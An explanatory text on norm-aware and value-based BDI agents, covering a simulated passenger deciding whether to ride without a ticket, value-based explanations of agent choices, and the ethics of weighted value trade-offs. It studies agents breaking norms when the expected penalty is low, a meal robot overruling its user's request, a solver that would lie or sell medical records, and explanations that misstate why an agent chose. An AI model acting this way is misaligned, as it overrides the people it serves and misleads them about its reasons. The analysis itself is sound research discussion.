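With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5, which is less than the expected fine of 1.5, so the agent buys it. With a factor of 2, the ticket counts as 2, so the agent risks the fine. In the last situation, an agent unaware of the norm would take public transport because it seems free. Once the agent considers the ticket and the fine, driving is cheaper, so the norm changes the whole plan.

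An agent with a factor of 1, which neither favours nor resents public spending, also buys a ticket, because an agent breaks the norm only if its factor is 1.5 or higher. At exactly 1.5, the two plans tie, and the agent rides without a ticket because the "violate" plan comes first in the published code.

In the tree, breaking the norm leads to a loss of reputation as well as a possible fine, but the preference rules compare only speed, cost and sustainability. An agent that cared about its reputation would need another rule. The rules also rank walking last whether or not the agent values sustainability. Since ride-sharing is always available, the agent never walks, even if its workplace is next door.

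### What the evaluation covers

The six situations show that the method can produce all three responses to a norm. They do not show that its choices would suit real passengers, because the method's designers based all six on one scenario and chose the costs and preferences themselves. Winikoff and colleagues have not yet built a larger system or measured how much the comparisons slow an agent down.

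They also describe four changes to the example to show that norms are easy to add and modify. Exempting children under five, and people aged 65 or over outside peak hours, requires a new definition of a paying passenger but no new plans. Reduced fares need a second tree with four plans, because passengers can now break the norm in two ways: by travelling without a ticket, or by travelling on a reduced ticket without the card that entitles them to it. The existing travel plans stay the same, apart from the link.

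Another change is that the agent's preferences still guide its choice after a plan fails, whereas the simplest recovery plan in Cranefield and colleagues' method goes back to choosing by file order. For example, suppose a norm limits the agent to working from home three days a week. Once it has used up those days, it sets out for the office. If the journey fails and the agent is running late for a meeting, punctuality matters more than the limit, so it breaks the norm and works from home.

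The method does not fully handle norms that forbid a state, such as being on a train without a ticket. To obey such a norm, the agent would have to predict which plans lead to that state, and BDI platforms do not normally look ahead. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that usually causes the state, so the agent must not board without a ticket. This often works, but it would not cover a passenger whose ticket expires during the journey. They propose extending the method with look-ahead planning or with summaries of what each plan could bring about.

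### Earlier norm-aware languages

Researchers had been designing agents that could deliberately break norms since at least 2000, but usually by changing the agent language or its interpreter. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents*, a 2017 comparison of such languages, describes NoA as an exception whose agents always comply with norms, because they have no goals or values of their own that could conflict with a norm.

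*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a language for agents that have to meet deadlines. In its example, an agent has promised to review conference papers and will be blacklisted if it is late. It may still miss the deadline if it has to deal with a family emergency. The programmer ranks goals and sanctions by importance, and one goal outweighs any number of less important ones. Without this assumption, working out the best schedule would be intractable. The agent obeys a norm only to avoid the sanction, so it has no counterpart to the factor that makes some passengers willing to pay for a ticket.

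*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues) presents ν-BDI, which restricts how an agent can carry out a plan instead of removing the plan. For example, if a norm forbids moving flood victims to an unsafe area, the agent can still use its evacuation plan with a different destination. It can also break norms selectively when it could not otherwise reach its goal. *Run-time norm compliance in BDI agents* (Lee, Padget and colleagues) extends Jason to handle norms that arrive while the agent is running. Winikoff and colleagues leave norms that arrive at run time to future work, since their method would have to add plans while the agent is running.

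Winikoff and colleagues compare their 2026 method with seven earlier approaches and conclude that none of the seven can add steps to comply with a norm. Whether this is true of N-2APL depends on what counts as adding steps. N-2APL turns an obligation into a new goal with its own plan, so the agent takes extra steps, but they are not part of the plan that the norm affects. The clearer advantage of the 2026 method is that it lets an agent deliberately violate a norm without requiring changes to the interpreter.

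### Breaking a rule for the sake of its purpose

The passenger without a ticket breaks the norm because a possible fine costs less than the fare. In 2017, Trevor Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil proposed a different justification, based on the values the norm is meant to serve. Their justification uses the same value-based argumentation that resolved the case of Hal and the insulin.

The main example is the British rule to drive on the left, which serves both safety and progress. Suppose a parked car blocks the lane. A driver who obeys the rule must either stop, which is safe but makes no progress, or hit the parked car. If nothing is coming the other way, moving to the right lets the driver make progress without endangering anyone, so breaking the rule serves its purpose better than obeying it. Driving on the pavement would also get past the parked car, but it could endanger pedestrians. The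 values therefore determine how to break the rule as well as whether to break it.

If another car is approaching, the choice depends on how the driver ranks the values. A driver who puts safety first waits, while one who puts progress first may pull out and rely on the other driver to stop. The argument also depends on predicting what the other driver will do.

In the train example, an agent using this approach would check whether riding without a ticket promotes a value it ranks above the public good. If it ranks the public good above its own wealth, it would buy a ticket even if there were no inspectors, but with wealth ranked higher it could justify riding free. The approach therefore makes compliance less dependent on enforcement only if the agent's ranking is acceptable, and which rankings are acceptable is an ethical question.

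*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) calls agents norm-aware if they can decide whether to comply with norms, and value-aware if they can also help to create and revise norms by considering the values behind them. The train passenger is norm-aware. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) proposes value-aware agents that judge a norm by the outcomes it encourages, using formal reasoning or simulation. Such an agent could conclude that a norm needs replacing, not just that it should break it today. The paper does not include an implementation.

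### A flaw or a requirement?

The argument for letting agents violate norms is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Bench-Capon and Modgil use the example of a park that keeps vehicles out with bollards to protect visitors. If a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance. An agent that could never break a norm would likewise follow it even when an exception was needed.

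*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates a rescue vehicle that has to reach an assigned victim before a deadline, under a norm that forbids it to enter hazard zones. Over 1,000 random maps, an agent that ignored the norm completed 72.6% of its assigned rescues, while one that always obeyed it completed 81.3%. The obedient agent did better because crossing a hazard zone took six times as long as crossing ordinary ground.

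When the researchers removed this delay, the agent that ignored the norm completed every assigned rescue, while the agent that obeyed it completed 81.1%. Entering a hazard zone no longer had any harmful effect in the simulation, so obeying the norm prevented almost a fifth of the rescues and had no benefit. A real rescue robot might not know whether a norm still served a purpose, and a mistake could destroy the robot or injure the people on board.

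The argument against letting agents violate norms is that an agent may treat a penalty as a price. Suppose the fine is 15 and inspectors catch one fare dodger in ten, so the expected fine is 1.5. If the operator halves the number of inspections, the expected fine falls to 0.75, and an agent with a factor of 1 stops buying tickets. One such passenger makes little difference, but thousands of copies of the same program would all stop paying at once.

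In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should make AI agents obey the law, because agents as capable as human experts could otherwise commit crimes that threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that governments should verify that such agents obey the law before giving them public power, and that the agents should obey it even when someone tells them not to.

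Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, take a position between the two. They describe a robot taxi that refuses to make an illegal U-turn on an empty street with no cameras or police. An agent that considered only the expected fine would make the turn. Slavkovik and colleagues would still let the passenger overrule the taxi, for example to reach a hospital, after the taxi has explained which norm it would break and the passenger has accepted liability. The passenger could not overrule a refusal that protects other people from danger.

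This leaves the decision to break a norm with a person who can answer for it, but it works only if someone is available. For an agent working alone, a programmer using Winikoff and colleagues' method can decide for each norm whether the agent may break it. If the programmer leaves out the "violate" plan, the agent cannot break the norm, but it may get stuck. For example, if the ticket machine is broken, the agent cannot take the train, even to reach a hospital.

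## Can the agent explain its choices by its values?

A BDI agent can explain an action by citing the beliefs, goals and valuings behind it, and people in two surveys preferred explanations that included valuings. Whether such an explanation is true depends on how the agent made its choice.

Cranefield and colleagues argued in 2017 that a few stable values could explain many unrelated decisions, and that users who knew these values could predict what the agent would do next. They left generating the explanations to future work. In *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021), Winikoff and colleagues presented a way to generate explanations from valuings, such as "better coffee" or "cheaper".

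### Why did Jo go to the shop?

Their example is Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and wants coffee. He has three options:

| Source | Available if | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Jo can get a staff card | Bad | None |
| Ann's office | Ann is there | Good | None |
| Shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

Avoiding the kitchen's "coffee-like substance" matters most to Jo. He also wants to save money and not walk far.

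In the goal-plan tree, each option is a sequence of actions, such as going to the shop, paying and getting the coffee. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before Jo can do it, and postconditions, which are true afterwards. Each option also has a label for its quality, cost and distance.

To answer "why did you do A?", the program needs this tree and a record of what the agent did. It works down from the top of the tree and collects reasons, skipping any branch in which nothing happened before A, because that branch could not have influenced A. The time this takes grows linearly with the size of the tree.

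The most important reasons concern choices between options. Suppose Ann is out, and Jo goes to the shop although he could have used the kitchen. The program collects three reasons:

- Jo had money, so the shop was possible.
- Ann was not in her office, so her coffee was not possible.
- Jo preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's, which was the only other option available.

If Ann had been in, the program would leave out the second reason and report that Jo preferred the shop to both alternatives. An earlier method by Maaike Harbers explained an action only by the goal and the beliefs that made it possible. Its explanation would include Jo's money but not Ann's absence, which may be the real reason he had to spend it.

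The program then adds reasons that do not concern a choice. If someone asks why Jo paid at the shop, one reason is that he had to pay before he could get the coffee. The program finds this reason, which Winikoff and colleagues call a link, by matching the postcondition of one action to the precondition of a later one. Another reason is Jo's desire to get coffee from the shop. The program leaves out the broader goal of getting coffee because the specific one is more informative.

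The program treats failed attempts separately. Suppose Jo walks to Ann's office, finds that Ann has left for a meeting, and goes to the shop instead. The program ignores the failed branch when it collects the other reasons, then adds to the explanation that Jo tried to get coffee from the office and failed.

Finally, a second algorithm turns the reasons into English. If Jo chose the kitchen, the explanation can say that the coffee there was worse but cheaper and closer. However, the explanation does not always include a drawback. In one published example, quality and price matter equally and Jo starts near the shop. The explanation is that the shop is better on quality and distance. This is true, but it omits that the shop is the most expensive of the three options.

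### Two surveys of what people prefer

For the first survey, the researchers recruited 109 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 50 US cents each. Of these, 81 were men, and about a third had some programming experience. The participants read the coffee story and learned which coffee Jo had chosen, which differed between three groups. They then ranked five explanations, written by hand to match different methods. In slightly reworded form, the group that saw Jo go to Ann's office read:

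| Type of reason | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Valuing and belief | It's the best coffee I could get, and I had no money |
| General valuing | It's the best coffee I could get |
| Specific valuing | It's better than the kitchen's coffee and cheaper than the shop's |
| Beliefs | I had no money, and Ann was in |
| Goal and belief (Harbers) | I wanted coffee, and Ann was in |

Winikoff and colleagues report that people most liked explanations that gave a specific valuing or combined a valuing with a belief. Those who saw Jo go to the shop or the kitchen preferred the combination to a valuing alone. People liked the general valuing least, except in the group that saw Jo go to the shop, which had the best coffee.

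The evidence is weaker within individual groups. Among the 42 people who saw Jo go to Ann's office, neither of the two leading explanations ranked significantly above the explanations without valuings.

For the second survey, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used a different scenario. A phone assistant called SAM knows that its user gets home on foot, by bicycle or by bus. One day it buys a bus ticket without asking, and the user, who normally walks or cycles, presses a "please explain" button. The fullest explanation has four elements:

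- *Beliefs*: no bicycle was available, but money was.
- *Valuing*: the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- *Link*: SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus.
- *Desire*: SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus.

The 74 participants came from lectures at a New Zealand business school, emails to students at two colleagues' institutions, and social media. They rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible five explanations were, then ranked them. The explanation with beliefs and a valuing came first. The full explanation and the valuing on its own shared second place, and the two explanations without a valuing came last.

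Winikoff and Sidorenko then estimated how much each element changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation:

| Element | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Valuing | +1,002.3% |
| Belief | +127% |
| Desire | +71.6% |
| Link | −68.65% |

An increase of 1,002.3% multiplies the odds by about eleven. If two explanations were equally popular, adding a valuing to one of them would lead about eleven people in twelve to prefer it.

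The true effect may be smaller. In a separate analysis of the same rankings, the explanation with beliefs and a valuing scored 0.475 and the one with beliefs alone scored −1.077. The difference of 1.552 multiplies the odds of preferring the explanation with the valuing by e^1.552 ≈ 4.7. The two analyses should agree, since four elements are enough to describe all the differences between the five explanations. Even the lower figure is a large effect and would mean that about five people in six prefer the explanation with the valuing.

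The result for links is harder to interpret because only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. However, they did not simply prefer shorter explanations, since the two they liked least were the shortest.

### Does an explanation help people understand the agent?

Neither survey answers this question. When participants rated an explanation as comprehensible, they meant that they understood the text. Nobody asked them to predict what Jo or SAM would do next, or to recognise a bad decision. Each participant also saw only one decision, so the surveys could not test whether the same few values help people make sense of many decisions, which is the advantage Cranefield and colleagues expected from values. The explanations did not name any values, only valuings about speed or the quality of the coffee.

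A better test would show people several of an agent's choices about meals, with or without explanations, and then ask them to predict whether it will choose walking or driving.

*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared people who received explanations with people who received none. It also tested a shorter kind of explanation, which answers "why did you do X instead of Y?" and leaves out reasons that do not distinguish the two. Suppose Jo used his own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six reasons, including that Ann was out and that he preferred the kitchen to the shop. If someone asks why he didn't borrow a colleague's card, it is enough to say that he had his own card and preferred to use it.

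The participants read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median scores for contrastive explanations were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, while the medians for full explanations were between 3 and 3.2. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

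This is a reason to avoid long explanations, but it is weak evidence about valuings because none of the explanations in the study contained one. They listed beliefs and goals, many of them obvious. The robot, for instance, explained that it took the ingredients from the cupboard because it had not collected them yet and wanted to make pancakes. More trust is also an improvement only if the system deserves it, and since both systems behaved sensibly throughout, the study could not show whether an explanation helps people notice a mistake.

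### Is the explanation true?

People may prefer an explanation of an agent's choice that is false. Winikoff and colleagues infer that an agent preferred the option it took to any other that was available. This is correct for Jo, who compares his options when he has to choose, but it can be wrong for an agent whose constraint solver chooses a whole course of action at once, because the solver may accept a worse option now for the sake of a later step. Neither paper reports this conflict, which is inferred from how the two methods work.

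The meal robot provides an example. Suppose all four values are at 50, with targets of 100 and equal saliences. The choice of dish affects only desire, so judged by that step alone, pizza is better. The solver nevertheless picks the frozen meal because of the later steps:

| Level after the meal | Frozen meal | Local pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | 60 | 70 |
| Health | 60 | 47 |
| Wealth | 43 | 30 |
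| Sustainability | 65 | 58.5 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls (lower is better) | 7,674 | 10,331.25 |

If the user asks why the robot chose the frozen meal, the explanation from the 2021 method is that the robot preferred it to pizza. The labels at that point in the tree cover only desire, so the user could conclude that the robot thinks they like frozen meals more than pizza, even though its numbers represent them as liking pizza more.

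This problem doesn't show up in the coffee example because each option's label covers all its important consequences, including the price and the walk. In the meal robot's tree, many consequences of choosing a dish belong to separate goals.

Sometimes the agent has no preference to report. In the earlier example, where health was 11 points short and wealth 10 short, the best combination was one health plan and one wealth plan, and it made no difference which sub-goal got which. The agent can truthfully explain only its choice of combination. If it said it preferred wealth for one sub-goal and health for the other, it would be inventing that preference.

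The context conditions that Cranefield and colleagues add to the plans can cause a different error. An explanation program that read them would treat pizza as impossible, even though the pizzeria was open and the solver had rejected pizza. To avoid this, the program has to use the original conditions.

The method can also present a choice made by file order as a preference. When a recovery plan goes back to choosing by file order, the explanation would still be that the robot preferred the plan it took.

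### What a faithful explanation would need

The agent would have to record whether it made each choice by using the solver, by comparing the options directly, or by file order. If it used the solver, it would also have to save the value states, targets, saliences and beliefs the solver used. The value states change once the user has eaten, so a calculation made afterwards might favour a different meal.

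With this record, the agent could answer "why not pizza?" by running the solver again with one extra condition, that the dish must be pizza. The solver would return the best course of action that includes pizza, which in this example is the local one. The agent could then compare the two meals value by value and answer that pizza would have pleased the user 10 points more, but the frozen meal left health and wealth each 13 points higher and sustainability 6.5 points higher. For a tree this small, the extra run should take well under a second.

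This explanation covers the whole meal and names the values that determined the choice. A user who thinks the robot exaggerates the harm of pizza can see that health counted heavily against it, ask where the number came from, and correct it if it is wrong.

*Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari) answers questions of the form "why X rather than Y?" for AgentSpeak agents. It reconstructs the situation in which the agent decided, using the triggers and context conditions of the agent's plans and a record of its execution. For a value-based agent, the record would also have to contain the solver's inputs. Without them, it could show that the solver chose the frozen meal, but not why.

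## Does acting on stated values make an agent ethical?

An agent that acts on stated values is ethical only if the values, the priorities among them and the way it trades them off are all acceptable, and the program cannot settle any of this for itself. Cranefield and colleagues begin from the observation that autonomous agents increasingly have to make moral decisions, and they want a care robot to uphold the values of its user and of society. They do not argue that the robot's choices are therefore ethical. Such an argument would need three premises:

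1. The listed values are the right ones.
2. The priorities among them are acceptable.
3. Trading the values off against each other is a permissible way to decide.

If all three are true, and the value annotations are accurate, then the course of action that the solver picks is ethical.

Bench-Capon (2020), who compares agents built on three kinds of ethical theory in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, calls an agent ethical if its behaviour would count as ethical in a human being. The agent needs no conscience, because the ethics belongs to its designer. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish full moral agents, which can decide their own criteria for right and wrong, from programs that only apply criteria. They conclude that whoever develops or deploys such a program must ensure that its reasoning is ethical. The three premises are therefore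 claims about decisions that people made before the robot began serving meals.

### The right values

Schwartz's theory describes what people pursue, not what they ought to pursue. His ten values include power and hedonism. An office assistant that acted on its owner's desire for power might hide information from the owner's rivals. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, point out that some values, such as social justice, concern how people ought to treat others, while self-enhancement may have less to do with ethics.

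A designer can reply that nobody has to use the whole list, and that including pleasure doesn't make a list immoral. A robot that ignored whether an old person enjoyed their food would be a poor carer, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham judged actions by the happiness they produced. This is a good defence of the values on the list, but it doesn't address the missing ones. The meal robot's four values are all its user's own. Suppose it could get a discount by falsely telling the pizzeria that its user was a student. The lie would save money and affect none of the other three values, so the solver would rank lying above paying full price. A programmer could add honesty as a fifth value, but only after thinking of the problem.

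It is also unclear whose values should count. Cranefield and colleagues mention society's values, but they make assisting the user, in line with the user's own values, the robot's highest value. A care home that owned the robot and paid for the food might want it to prioritise different values. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) calls for a clear chain of responsibility that links an agent's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer and developer. With such a chain, a relative could find out that the care home had doubled the salience of wealth, but whether it should have done so would still be open to dispute.

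Adding everyone's values together is itself an ethical choice. Suppose two residents share a robot that cooks one dinner for both, and each has their own value states. One dinner would leave the first resident with a total squared shortfall of 1,000 and the second with 5,000. Another would leave each of them with 3,200. The first dinner has the lower sum (6,000 against 6,400), but the second dinner leaves the worse-off resident with a smaller shortfall. Tzeng and Dignum argue that combining people's values is a normative problem, "not merely an optimization problem". They would represent the parties as separate agents that negotiate, as residents and developers do over a city plan. Negotiation lets each party object, though it can also favour whoever can hold out longest.

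*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 articles, defines value alignment as an ongoing process, part of which is balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. On that view, a designer cannot establish the first premise once and for all by choosing a good list of values.

### Acceptable priorities

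The solver works equally well with any priorities. It picks the "evil" pizza for a user who gives sustainability no weight. Similarly, the agent in the work on norms rides without a ticket if it opposes public spending strongly enough. Neither program has a criterion by which the priorities themselves could be mistaken.

The best defence of a robot that acts on its user's stated values is that people are entitled to different priorities, and that respecting them treats the user as an adult. Bench-Capon holds that values may be objective while preferences between them remain a matter of individual taste. He gives the example of Achilles, who chose glory and an early death over a long life in obscurity, and nobody thought less of him. But this entitlement has limits, and they cannot be worked out from the values alone.

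Bench-Capon therefore looks for a firmer basis in human needs, using Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. The hierarchy has five levels, from food and sleep at the bottom to fulfilling one's potential at the top, and the lower needs come first. The test case is based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, an agent can work, which builds up a store of food, or play, which is more fun. In winter, an agent that played has no food and will die unless a worker shares its surplus, which the worker could instead use for a feast.

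According to a hierarchy of needs, everyone should work in summer, because food belongs to the lowest level and solitary play to one of the highest. Immediate pleasure would favour play for everyone, but the needs-based reason holds whatever a particular agent enjoys. The winter decision is harder, and the hierarchy cannot settle it alone because it doesn't account for what someone deserves. The grasshopper's need for food is more basic than the ant's need for a feast, so it seems the ant should share. But the grasshopper is hungry through its own choice, and Bench-Capon objects that sharing would condone that choice at the ant's expense.

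Needs would stop a meal robot from starving its user to save money, but few meal choices involve such an emergency. A simpler safeguard is a small minimum salience for any value that protects other people. In the worked example where the "evil" pizza narrowly wins, a salience of 0.04 for sustainability would be enough to make the frozen meal the best choice if sustainability stood at 50. Setting the minimum is itself a moral judgement, but the designer makes it openly and others can dispute it.

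### Values that change

Priorities that were acceptable when the robot arrived may later become unacceptable. The value states in the 2017 model change, but they record how well a value is satisfied, not how much the user cares about it. A user who became worried about the climate at 75 would want a higher target for sustainability, but the model's targets are fixed.

Tzeng and Dignum argue that agents should treat values as changing over the long term, but must not mistake a temporary compromise for a change. In their example, a manager tells an employee who values honesty to withhold some information from a client during negotiations. An assistant would be wrong to respond by lowering the employee's target for honesty. However, a single act looks the same whether it reflects a compromise or a change in values, and an assistant that treated every departure from past behaviour as a compromise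 would never learn that the employee's values had changed.

Behaviour also shapes values, as Tzeng and Dignum point out, and a robot influences its user's behaviour. If a robot often serves pizza, its user may come to like pizza and ask for it. If the robot then infers from those requests that enjoyment has become more important to the user, it is adapting to a value it helped to create. Asking users what they care about is safer than inferring it from what they eat, but the robot's earlier choices may have influenced their answers too.

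Dennis and Fisher suggest a partial safeguard for agents that learn their users' priorities. After learning, the agent could check its choices in a set of standard scenarios and raise an alarm if the new priorities led it to choose something contrary to ordinary ethics. Their suggestion is for agents that store what they learn explicitly. The saliences and targets of the 2017 model are explicit, so a programmer could add such a check without redesigning the agent.

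### Trading one value for another

Even with the right values and sensible priorities, a weighted sum allows a large gain in one value to pay for a violation of another. Suppose the robot also considers privacy, and a supermarket offers free dinners in exchange for the user's medical records. All targets are 100 and all saliences are 1. The deal would raise wealth from 40 to 70 and lower privacy from 100 to 80:

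| | Wealth shortfall | Privacy shortfall | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the deal | 60 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Sell the records | 30 | 20 | 1,300 |

The solver sells the records. It would refuse only if privacy fell by 52 points or more, since 30² + 52² = 3,604. Squaring therefore penalizes a serious violation heavily but does not rule out any action.

The problem is worse when a value is above its target. If honesty has a target of 100 and a current level of 120, a lie that lowers it by 15 points leaves it at 105. The shortfall is zero before and after, so the lie carries no penalty. This rule makes sense for enjoyment, since someone who has just had a fine dinner can do without another, but it makes little sense for honesty, because months of telling the truth do not justify a lie.

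Still, it would be wrong to reject all trade-offs. Anyone who eats cake on a birthday gives up a little health for enjoyment, and a person who refuses to weigh the two still has to either eat the cake or leave it. The third premise is plausible for most of what the meal robot does, because the same person bears the costs and gets the benefits. It is least plausible when the value protects somebody else, or protects the user from being betrayed for someone else's gain.

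How far one accepts trade-offs depends partly on one's ethical theory. Consequentialist theories judge an action by its results, so they accept trade-offs in principle. Morgan and Wyner found that research on value-based reasoning often uses consequentialism, and Wyner and colleagues describe their own model as a form of it. Their version is pluralistic (it has several values that do not reduce to one), act-based (it evaluates one act at a time), preferential (the agent aims to satisfy its own value preferences) and satisficing (a good enough result will do).

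The solver's objective is also pluralistic and preferential, but the solver looks for the best available result instead of a good enough one. The word "preferential" matters because the meal robot considers one person's values, while Bentham's principle was the greatest happiness of the greatest number. A utilitarian could object to the robot as strongly as a believer in absolute duties could, because its calculation leaves out the people who make and deliver the pizza.

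Deontological theories judge an action by whether it conforms to moral rules, whatever its results. Bench-Capon notes that an agent built this way only follows rules, since the designer does the moral thinking. The rules may conflict, obeying them may do obvious harm, and nobody can list every exception. Virtue ethics instead judges an action by whether it shows traits such as honesty or generosity, and relies on practical wisdom to weigh different moral reasons. Bench-Capon found few if any agents of this kind and proposes to build them with value-based practical reasoning, the approach used to decide whether Hal could take Carla's insulin.

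Wyner and colleagues interpret reasoning about values as consequentialist, while Bench-Capon interprets it as a form of virtue ethics. Neither label would make the meal robot any safer. A programmer could add something like a duty to the 2017 model by annotating the act of lying with a loss of 40 points of honesty, whatever the lie leads to. But a big enough gain elsewhere would still outweigh that loss, and a believer in duties rejects such trade-offs.

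### Options without a common measure

Adding up shortfalls assumes that privacy and wealth can be measured on a common scale, which many philosophers deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some call values incommensurable if we can rank them but cannot put numbers on the differences. Others reserve the word for cases where even a ranking is impossible. A weighted sum needs those numbers, so even the first kind of incommensurability undermines it.

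Choice is still possible despite incommensurability. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* quotes an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Justice and mercy may have no common unit, but a state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than a parking attendant's merciful decision not to write a ticket.

Chang herself goes further in the New Statesman (2021), arguing that when someone agonises between two careers, neither may be better, yet they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the matter, but for most people it wouldn't. A solver, however, would always choose the improved option. If two dinners both had a total of 5,000, saving one euro on either would make it the winner. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard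 Choices*, argues that agents which optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options.

In an interview with Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Ruth Chang proposes that designers teach AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who resolve them by committing to one option. She argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts the values involved. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) maintain that a fully autonomous robot could not make such a commitment itself. They also point out that parity is not transitive. One job may be on a par with a second, and the second with a third, although the first is clearly better than the third, a pattern that no set of total scores can reproduce.

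The meal robot could ask its user whenever the two best totals are close. This would catch some hard choices, but the totals depend on putting all the values on one scale, so options that are on a par could still have very different totals. A better test is to vary the saliences and see when the winner changes. With all four levels at 50, the frozen meal stays ahead of every pizza until desire has almost five times the salience of the other values, so there is little reason to ask. If changing a salience by a tenth were enough to change the winner, the robot should ask. The test still relies on a common scale and on someone's judgment of which saliences are reasonable, but it doesn't treat one set of weights as correct. Wang considers human involvement insufficient in many settings, but it is sufficient here because the user is in the next room and can be asked.

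### Limits that come before the optimisation

A programmer who believes that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve can forbid them before the solver compares anything. In the supermarket example, this takes one extra condition:

```
sell_records = 0
```

The agent can no longer trade the medical records for any number of free dinners, and the solver finds the best of the remaining courses of action. Limiting the act works better than limiting the level of the value. The condition S(privacy) ≥ 90 would also rule out the deal, but if privacy had already decayed to 85 and no plan for dinner raised it, every meal would break the condition.

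In Wyner and colleagues' approach, the agent sets a minimum score for each value, and an outcome is acceptable only if it meets every minimum. Suppose the minimum is 1 for privacy and 2 for law enforcement. An outcome that scores 1 and 3 passes, while one that scores 2 and 1 fails, and would still fail if its privacy score were 10. A high score on one value therefore can't make up for a failing score on another, as it can in a weighted sum. But the agent chooses its own minimums, and an agent that set them all to zero would accept nearly any outcome. Wyner and colleagues say they are not proposing a "moral machine".

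Strict limits have dangers too. If every option breaks a limit, the solver returns nothing and the robot does nothing, which may be the worst choice. A limit can also forbid the wrong thing, as Dennis and Fisher found with a program for a smart home. The program followed a doctrine from Catholic theology, the principle of double effect, which allows an action with bad side effects if the good outweighs the bad but never allows a bad effect to be the means to a good one.

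The developers scored people's safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity. They then simulated a fire at night, when people could leave only if the lights were on, because otherwise they could not see. The program ruled out the evacuation because it used a bad effect, having the lights on, as the means to a good one.

Dennis and Fisher use this case to argue that stakeholders' approval of an agent's stated values is not enough. Anyone reading the model would have seen that safety mattered ten times as much as electricity, and would probably have approved it. The team could not agree on a repair at first. They now lean towards treating the electricity as a further effect of having the lights on, and no longer as part of the means of escape.

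An agent that simply added the values would have got 10 − 1 = 9 and evacuated the house. The example therefore shows the risk of banning trade-offs as much as the risk of trusting them. Hard limits suit a short list of acts that the designer can name and that are wrong in almost any circumstances, such as selling medical records. Weighing values is usually safer for other acts.

### Overriding the user's wish

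If the user asks for pizza and the solver picks the frozen meal, the robot overrules an adult about their own dinner. In the 2017 model, following the user's wishes, called desire, is one of four values, so the other three can outweigh it. When desire is above its target, for example because the user got what they wanted last week, the new wish doesn't count at all.

Cranefield and colleagues could answer that the robot is not imposing anyone else's standards, since health is the user's own value and people sometimes ask their friends to keep them away from cigarettes or cake. That is a fair answer if the user set the priorities, knew that the robot would enforce them and can change their mind. But if a programmer set all the targets to 100 and the user never saw them, the answer is poor, because being old and needing help with meals does not make someone unable to decide what to eat.

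The robot can respect the request and still use values. If the programmer turns a clear request into a condition (*food* = 1), the solver has to choose pizza, but it can still compare the local company with the multinational, and walking with driving. The robot could also mention that the frozen meal would be healthier. Exceptions are reasonable for a dangerous allergy, or for a user who no longer understands the consequences. A doctor or guardian should decide on these exceptions in advance, because the solver cannot determine whether someone is competent.

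Cranefield and colleagues describe their robot both as a companion that advises on healthy living and as a system that makes decisions on its user's behalf. The objection applies if the robot withholds the pizza, but not if it only gives advice.

### Ranked principles and proofs

Another way to limit trade-offs is to rank principles by how grave it is to break them. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) builds this ranking into a BDI agent's plan selection and shows that the agent's choices can be verified mathematically. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had presented an earlier version for an unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*.

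In normal flight, the aircraft uses ordinary plans that already obey the rules of the air. If no plan applies or the plans have failed, the agent asks a separate planner for new ones, each labelled with the principles it might violate. It compares two plans by the gravest principle on which they differ, and the plan with fewer violations at that rank wins. Here is the choice for an aircraft that is low on fuel and has no safe place to land, with 5 as the gravest rank:

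| Landing site | Principles at risk (rank) |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst because it is the only site that involves rank 5. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but the power lines also involve rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

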